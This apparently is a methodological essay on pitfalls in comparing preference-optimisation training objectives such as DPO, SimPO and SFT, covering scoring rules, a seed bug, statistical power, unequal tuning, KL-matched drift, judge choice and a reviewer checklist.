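Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while lenient scoring looks for a number anywhere in the text. Switching to lenient scoring drops SimPO from first to fourth at 7B and shrinks the gap between the best and worst methods from 9.4 points to 4.7. SimPO's rise to first place was therefore due to formatting. SFT ranks first at 1.5B and last at 7B under both rules, so formatting does not explain its fall. Li acknowledges the role of formatting in the body of the paper but attributes the reversal to model scale in the abstract.

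At 3 billion parameters, whether training helped depends on the scoring rule. SFT raised the strict score from 10.7 to 18.0 but lowered the lenient score from 62.9 to 44.3.

An implausibly low score is often a sign of this problem. The untrained 3B model had a lower strict score than the untrained 1.5B model (10.7 against 31.2), probably not because it was worse at mathematics. Since a change of format can also shift the score in a values test, the remedy is to score the same answers under two rules.

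### Changing the data and the loss together

The training data may also have caused SFT's fall. Li used reference solutions for SFT, but used pairs of answers the model had generated for DPO and related preference methods. The comparison between SFT and DPO therefore changes the data as well as the loss. The 7B model already scored 75.8 before training, so it may have had little left to learn from the reference solutions. Comparisons among the preference methods don't have this confound, because those methods all used model-generated pairs.

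*SHARD* contains a clearer example. Its method has a model rewrite its own answers to sensitive questions, then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers with SFT. One baseline instead uses DPO on a public dataset of human preferences, supposedly to isolate "the effect of additional training steps". But the baseline uses different prompts, answers and loss, so any of these could explain a better result for *SHARD*. Training on each dataset with each loss would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the loss.

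| Data | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Train on the preferred answers | The published baseline |
| The model's own answers | *SHARD* | Prefer the rewritten answer to the original |

The published comparison uses the models in two opposite corners of this table. Training the other two would require no new data, because each rewritten answer is already paired with its original.

Changing the training data alone can easily produce a difference as large as those researchers attribute to a loss. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models with DPO on each of five public preference datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. The average score over 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2 to 54.0 for a Llama model and from 57.0 to 59.6 for a Qwen model. Both ranges are wider than the roughly 1-point effect that Li attributes to the choice of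 loss function, although some of the spread may come from the fixed settings, which could suit one dataset better than another.

Readers can usually spot this problem in the description of the baselines. If each method uses its own dataset, the study compares whole training recipes, and its conclusions should be about those.

### Seeds that change nothing

Li discovered after the main experiments that the training seed had no effect on most runs. OXRL orders its training examples with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which uses a seed of 0 unless the programmer supplies another. OXRL didn't supply one, so every run saw the examples in the same order and the supposed repeats were identical. For example, DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18 with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

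After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods on the 1.5B model with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22, all below its original score. SimPO scored 36.85, 38.06 and 41.09, all below its original 43.44. The five methods ranked in the same order as before, but the bug had made SimPO look almost 5 points better than its new average and made its score appear to have no uncertainty.

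The fix did not reach every result. At 7B, the table still gives DPO, SFT and SimPO a standard deviation of 0.0 over two seeds, so each score effectively comes from a single run. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B under strict scoring could easily be chance. At 3B, the scores listed for seed 42 after the fix exactly match the original scores for DPO and SimPO, so they may be the old runs. In the five-seed comparison of DPO variants, 12 of the 20 objectives each had the same final loss across all five seeds, which Li attributes to the same bug, yet the accuracy of every objective varied between seeds. Identical models should give identical answers in this test, because it always takes the most probable token, so it is unclear what the published standard deviations measure.

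A standard deviation of exactly zero across seeds is the obvious sign of this bug, but readers won't see it in a paper that reports only averages. Comparing hashes of the first training batch across seeds would also reveal the bug, as would comparing hashes of the final weights, which should always differ.

The formula for the standard deviation also matters when there are only two or three seeds. DPO's two scores at 3B were 16.45 and 12.43. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs before taking the square root. The usual estimate divides by one less than the number of runs and gives 2.84.

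### Five seeds can't show "no difference"

The claim that no variant beats DPO depends on a significance test that could have detected only very large improvements. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.89 against DPO's 49.76. The difference of 4.12 points is 2.48 times the pooled standard deviation, a huge effect by the usual conventions. Li made 19 comparisons with DPO, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026, and ORPO's p-value of 0.013 did not meet it.

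The ordinary 95% interval for the difference between ORPO and DPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, so failing the test doesn't show that the two are equal. Li nevertheless concludes that "the upside is noise" and recommends plain DPO.

The paper also claims that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which doesn't fit its own data. DPO's standard deviation across seeds was 2.27 points, and using this figure for both objectives gives the following results.

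| | Threshold of 0.05 | Corrected threshold of 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference that five seeds per objective detect 80% of the time | 4.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Chance of detecting a 1-point difference | About 10% | About 1% |
| Seeds per objective for an 80% chance of detecting 1 point | About 82 | About 154 |

After the seed fix, DPO's three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.61. With this smaller figure, the smallest detectable difference with five seeds is about 1.2 points at the ordinary threshold and 2.1 at the corrected one, so the claim still fails. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is also very imprecise. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 4.7, which includes 2.27.

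An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen tolerance. A variant called Hinge averaged only 0.11 points higher than DPO, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +2.9. With a tolerance of 2 points, even this variant would fail the test, because the data can't rule out a larger difference. A study of values has the same problem if it reports that "the objectives did not differ significantly in drift" after a handful of runs.

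Rankings can also make noise look like a finding. Li reports that SimPO rose from last place to second on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. But only 0.54 points separated the best of the five methods from the worst, and the sampling of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points.

### Many comparisons

The choice of correction for multiple tests can change a paper's main finding. Bonferroni limits the chance of at least one false alarm among the 19 comparisons, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Under Benjamini–Hochberg with a 5% limit, SimPO is again the only variant that differs significantly from DPO. With a 10% limit, ORPO and another variant, DPOP, count as better than DPO, while SimPO and AlphaPO count as worse. A 10% limit is reasonable for choosing variants to test again,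 but too loose for recommending one to every developer. Researchers should specify the correction before seeing the results.

All 19 comparisons also use the same five DPO runs. If those runs scored 1 point too low by chance, every variant would look 1 point too good. The baseline should therefore have more seeds than any single variant. A standard rule is to multiply the number of runs by the square root of the number of comparisons, which gives about 22 DPO runs here. The 17 extra runs would cut the standard error of each comparison by about 22%.

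Studies of values can involve many significance tests. Comparing three objectives in pairs on 11 topics, with three stances per topic, takes 99 tests. At the 5% level, about five would be significant by chance even if the objectives had identical effects. If a paper highlights two or three striking topics without reporting the number of tests, those differences may be due to chance.

### Unequal tuning

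SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, at 11.5 points worse, but the settings may explain the gap. Li trained both methods with β = 0.1. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the method, searched only 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO and values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO. The documentation for PyTorch's *SimPOLoss* also gives a default of 2.0.

The same β scales different quantities in DPO and SimPO. DPO multiplies β by a log probability ratio summed over the whole response, while SimPO multiplies it by the average log probability per token. If the log probability of a 200-token response rises by an average of 0.2 per token, the quantity multiplied by β rises by 40 in DPO and by 0.2 in SimPO.

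A small β also makes SimPO's target margin almost unreachable. The chosen response meets the target when its average log probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β. With Li's margin of γ = 0.5 and β = 2, this difference is 0.25, so a typical token in the chosen response has to be about 1.3 times as probable as one in the rejected response. At β = 0.1, the difference is 5, so it has to be about 150 times as probable.

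SimPO weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the current lead. At β = 2, a pair loses about 65% of its weight as its lead grows from 0.2 to 1.0, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. At β = 0.1, the pair loses only 3%, so training keeps widening the lead on pairs that are already well separated. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) identifies this uneven effect as the reason SimPO is highly sensitive to β. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) instead describes SimPO as robust to its settings, but it recommends a β of 1.0 or 1.5, at least ten times the value in OXRL.

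Li defends the choice by arguing that the study used each method's published defaults, as most practitioners would, and that tuning 20 variants separately would have required too many runs. Li also considers tuning unlikely to change the conclusion, given the size of the null result. Limiting the number of runs is reasonable, but 0.1 is not SimPO's published default. Li's claim that tuning is unlikely to matter relies on ORPO's effect size of more than 2, but a large effect that narrowly fails a strict test is a reason to do more runs rather than dismiss tuning. SimPO did reach the highest strict score at 7B with the same β, which supports Li by showing that the setting is not disastrous for every model.

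Tuning can matter more than the choice to train with DPO at all. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points in chat quality, so the best would beat the worst in about 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by only 176 points, and some combinations left the model worse than before DPO. They trained each combination with only one seed. With the 16 combinations shown for this model, noise alone would typically separate the best from the worst by about 3.5 times the noise's standard deviation, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

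Good settings also did not carry over between small and large models. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine combinations of settings at every size. The rankings were similar between the 0.6B and 1.7B models and among the 4B, 8B and 14B models, but every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. Using the same settings for every size, as OXRL does, could therefore reverse the ranking of methods between small and large models even if the methods were equally good. No experiment has tested whether this explains the reversal in OXRL. The best settings also depended on the preference data. At 8B and 14B, the combination chosen on one dataset was the worst of the nine on the other.

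Even a careful search can favour the method with more settings to tune. The table shows the number of combinations of settings in three papers, assuming the researchers tried every one they list.

| Paper | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| *SimPO* | 12 | 48 |
| *Pre-DPO* | 15 | 20 |
| *Normalized Rewards* | 3 per learning rate | 15 per learning rate |

*Pre-DPO* (2025) comes closest to equality because it searches in two stages. It first fixes the learning rate and finds the two best combinations of the other settings, then tries four learning rates with each. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also tries 15 or 16 combinations per learning rate for the two new methods.

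If every combination of settings is equally good and scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the best of 12 will score about 3.7 points above the true average and the best of 48 about 5.1. The method with more settings therefore gains a 1.4-point advantage from luck. Giving every method the same number of trials, then retraining each winner with new seeds, removes most of this advantage. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings at about 30% of training correlated with final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90, so short runs can eliminate many poor settings with little compute.

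Researchers studying values also need to decide what to tune for. If they choose the settings with the least drift, every objective will look stable, perhaps because it barely trained. It is better to tune each objective for the quality the developer wants, such as helpfulness, and then measure drift in the chosen models. *Value Drifts* used a learning rate for DPO that was 20 times that of the other two methods. Tuning each method this way would at least have given it a chance to work well on those models and data. *SimPO* searched rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for every method, and the DPO rate in *Value Drifts* was ten times the top of that range.

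### Unequal distance from the reference model

Two well-tuned objectives can still move a model by different amounts. The one that moves it less will usually change its values less, simply because it changes everything less. A paper has this problem if it reports value drift at the end of training but not how far each model has moved from the reference model.

These invented results show how the conclusion can reverse.

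| KL divergence from the reference model | Change in autonomy share with DPO | Change in autonomy share with SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 (end of run) |
| 6 | 0.11 | |
| 12 | 0.20 (end of run) | |

At the end of training, DPO has changed the model's support for autonomy more than twice as much as SimPO has, but at the same KL divergence from the reference model, DPO has changed it less than half as much. To find this out, a researcher needs several checkpoints from each run and a plot of value change against KL divergence.

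Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, plot this kind of curve for reward instead of values. They compare PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method related to PPO) with best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also derive the largest reward gain possible under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$:

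$$\text{maximum gain} = \lambda\,\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the best possible model under that penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a supportive and a neutral reply a probability of 0.5 each, and only the supportive one earns a reward of 1. With $\lambda = 0.455$, the best model gives the supportive reply a probability of 0.9. The two divergences are 0.37 and 0.51, so the formula gives 0.455 × 0.88 = 0.40, which matches the rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

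On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-N came close to the limit. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it at every distance tested, so they moved the model further than its gain in reward required. Some of that extra movement could affect values, and a study could test this by adding value scores to the same plot. The published curves use the best run from a large search for each training method, so they don't show how much the results vary between seeds.

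The researcher has to measure KL divergence in the same way for every method. The divergence in the PPO penalty is an average over responses that the trained model generates:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x_i).$$

*SimPO* measures the divergence on preferred responses from a held-out dataset, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. It found that a larger β reduced the divergence for both DPO and SimPO, more sharply for DPO when β was high. Using the same β for both methods would therefore not give them the same divergence.

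Besides drift at matched KL, a study can report drift at the end of a normal run and at an equal gain in helpfulness, all from the same checkpoints. A developer who plans to use the standard settings needs to know the drift at the end of a normal run, whatever the KL distance. The comparison at equal helpfulness is also useful because the developer is training the model to get that gain.

### Resampling in place of retraining

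Training is expensive, so researchers often train each model once and estimate the uncertainty from its answers. *SHARD* tests significance by dividing the test prompts into three equal parts and by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws samples from the existing results. These methods estimate how much the result might change with other prompts, but not if the researchers trained the model again.

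Suppose one model trained with DPO and another trained with SimPO differ by 5 points, and bootstrapping gives a standard error of 1.5. The 95% interval is about ±2.9, so the difference looks secure. If each objective also has a standard deviation of 2.27 points across training seeds, the standard error rises to

$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2 \times 2.27^2} \approx 3.5,$$

and the interval widens to about ±6.9, which includes zero.

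A paper can report many seeds and still have trained only one model per objective, because "seed" may refer to sampling answers, shuffling the test or searching for settings. Mahadik and colleagues used 25 seeds to compare search methods, but they explain that these don't measure variation in training. Readers should check how many separately trained models each score is based on. If the budget allows only one model per objective, the paper can still report a difference between the two models, but not between the objectives.

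### Changing judges and choosing checkpoints

Changing the judge between tables can shift scores by more than the effect under study. In *SimPO*, the same DPO model scored 5.9 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 7.3 with GPT-4. Comparing a baseline scored by one judge with a new model scored by the other would show a 1.4-point difference even if the two models performed identically.

The choice of judge can also change which part of a method seems to matter. Removing length normalisation (the averaging over tokens) lowered SimPO's MT-Bench score from 6.0 to 5.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but left it at 7.3 with GPT-4. According to the SimPO paper, MT-Bench separates methods poorly, and the model without length normalisation did do much worse on two other benchmarks.

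Judging very small models may need particular care. When Mahadik and colleagues had two judges score the same answers, the judges' rankings of settings correlated at 0.90 or higher for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for 0.6 billion. The remedy is to have one judge score every answer, including the baselines', then repeat the scoring with a second judge that had no part in the training. *SHARD* used one model both to select its training examples and to score the results, which could have biased the results toward that model's preferences, but two judges with no role in the training agreed with it.

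Ablations can also mislead when researchers save many checkpoints and report the one with the best test result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best one will look about 0.03 better than it is, on average. Similarly, choosing the checkpoint with the least value drift makes a training objective seem to produce more stable values than it does. Errors in neighbouring checkpoints are often similar, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

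When an ablation compares methods at different checkpoints, often only a footnote discloses it. In OXRL's main table, two of the reinforcement learning results at 1.5B come from the first epoch (one pass through the data), while the standard run lasted three. The simplest remedy is to use the final checkpoint for every method. Otherwise the researcher can set aside, say, 100 of 400 scenarios for choosing a checkpoint and report the result on the other 300. Validation loss is not a safe substitute for these scenarios, because in one case in the study by Mahadik and colleagues, the setting with the lowest validation loss had the worst chat performance.

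### Training data with no value gap

Every training objective looks stable if the training data contain nothing that would change the model's values. *Value Drifts* found that the preferred and rejected responses in common preference datasets differ mostly in style. If training on such data with DPO, PPO or SimPO changes a model's values by no more than the noise floor, the experiment hasn't shown that any of these objectives preserves values.

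Researchers should measure the value gap between preferred and rejected responses before training, but the average gap can mislead them because *Value Drifts* measures it as a distance, which has no direction. Suppose that in half the pairs the preferred response supports immigration and the rejected one opposes it, and in the other half the reverse is true. Every pair could have a wide gap while the dataset as a whole pushes the model in neither direction. Researchers could detect this by also reporting the average signed difference in support.

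Inconsistent labels weaken training's effect in a similar way. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, a separate reward model's scores conflicted with the stated preference in 20% to 30% of pairs. These conflicts concerned general quality, but the same inconsistency in value preferences would also weaken training's effect. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest at a log ratio $h$ of 29 if 95% of comparable pairs favour support, but at 8.5 if only 70% do.

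The best safeguard is to also train on a second dataset that should change the model's values, like the synthetic pairs in *Value Drifts*. If an objective changes the values on this dataset but not on the ordinary one, the test can detect drift, and the ordinary data probably do little to change values. If the values change on neither dataset, the training may have been too weak.

### Refusals and bland answers that look like stability

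An objective can also keep a value score steady by making the model refuse some questions. Suppose a model initially answers every question about immigration and supports it in 30% of its answers. After training, it refuses half the questions and supports immigration in 60% of the answers it still gives. Support as a share of all questions is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, so the measured drift is zero, although support among the model's answers has doubled.

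If refusals have their own label, the researcher can compare stances on only the questions that both versions answered, since a model may refuse some kinds of question more than others. The researcher can also calculate the possible range of the model's overall support for immigration, which would be 0.30 if it would have supported immigration in none of the refused cases and 0.80 if it would have done so in all of them. With a range this wide, the researcher can't claim stability.

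Bland answers are harder to detect because they look like proper responses. One sign of them is that a judge reports almost only ties. *SHARD* had a judge compare original and rewritten answers to sensitive questions before any fine-tuning. For Qwen3.5 27B on one dataset, the judge picked a more helpful answer in 73.8% of comparisons but declared a tie on harmlessness in 100.0%. Both answers may have been safe every time, but a test that always ends in a tie can't show whether a subtler change took place. *SHARD* sensibly adds separate safety tests. For values, the researcher can include pairs of answers with a known difference in stance and check that the judge detects it. A coherence score helps to catch repetitive text.

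### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can check most of these points from the paper and its released files.

- Only the loss differs between the models, and they share the same data, starting model and amount of training.
- The paper gives the number of separately trained models behind each score, and different seeds produce different weights.
- A claim of "no difference" comes with an interval and a tolerance set in advance.
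- Every objective had a similar number of tuning trials within a sensible range, and the researchers retrained the chosen settings with new seeds.
- The results include drift at equal KL divergence, or at an equal gain in quality, as well as at the end of training.
- One judge and one scoring rule produced all the scores in a comparison, and a second judge or rule gives a similar result.
- The researchers chose checkpoints without using the reported test items.
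- The paper reports the total number of comparisons and how it corrected for them.
- The training data had a measured value gap with a clear direction, and at least one dataset moved the values.
- Refusals, unreadable answers and incoherent text appear separately from neutral answers.
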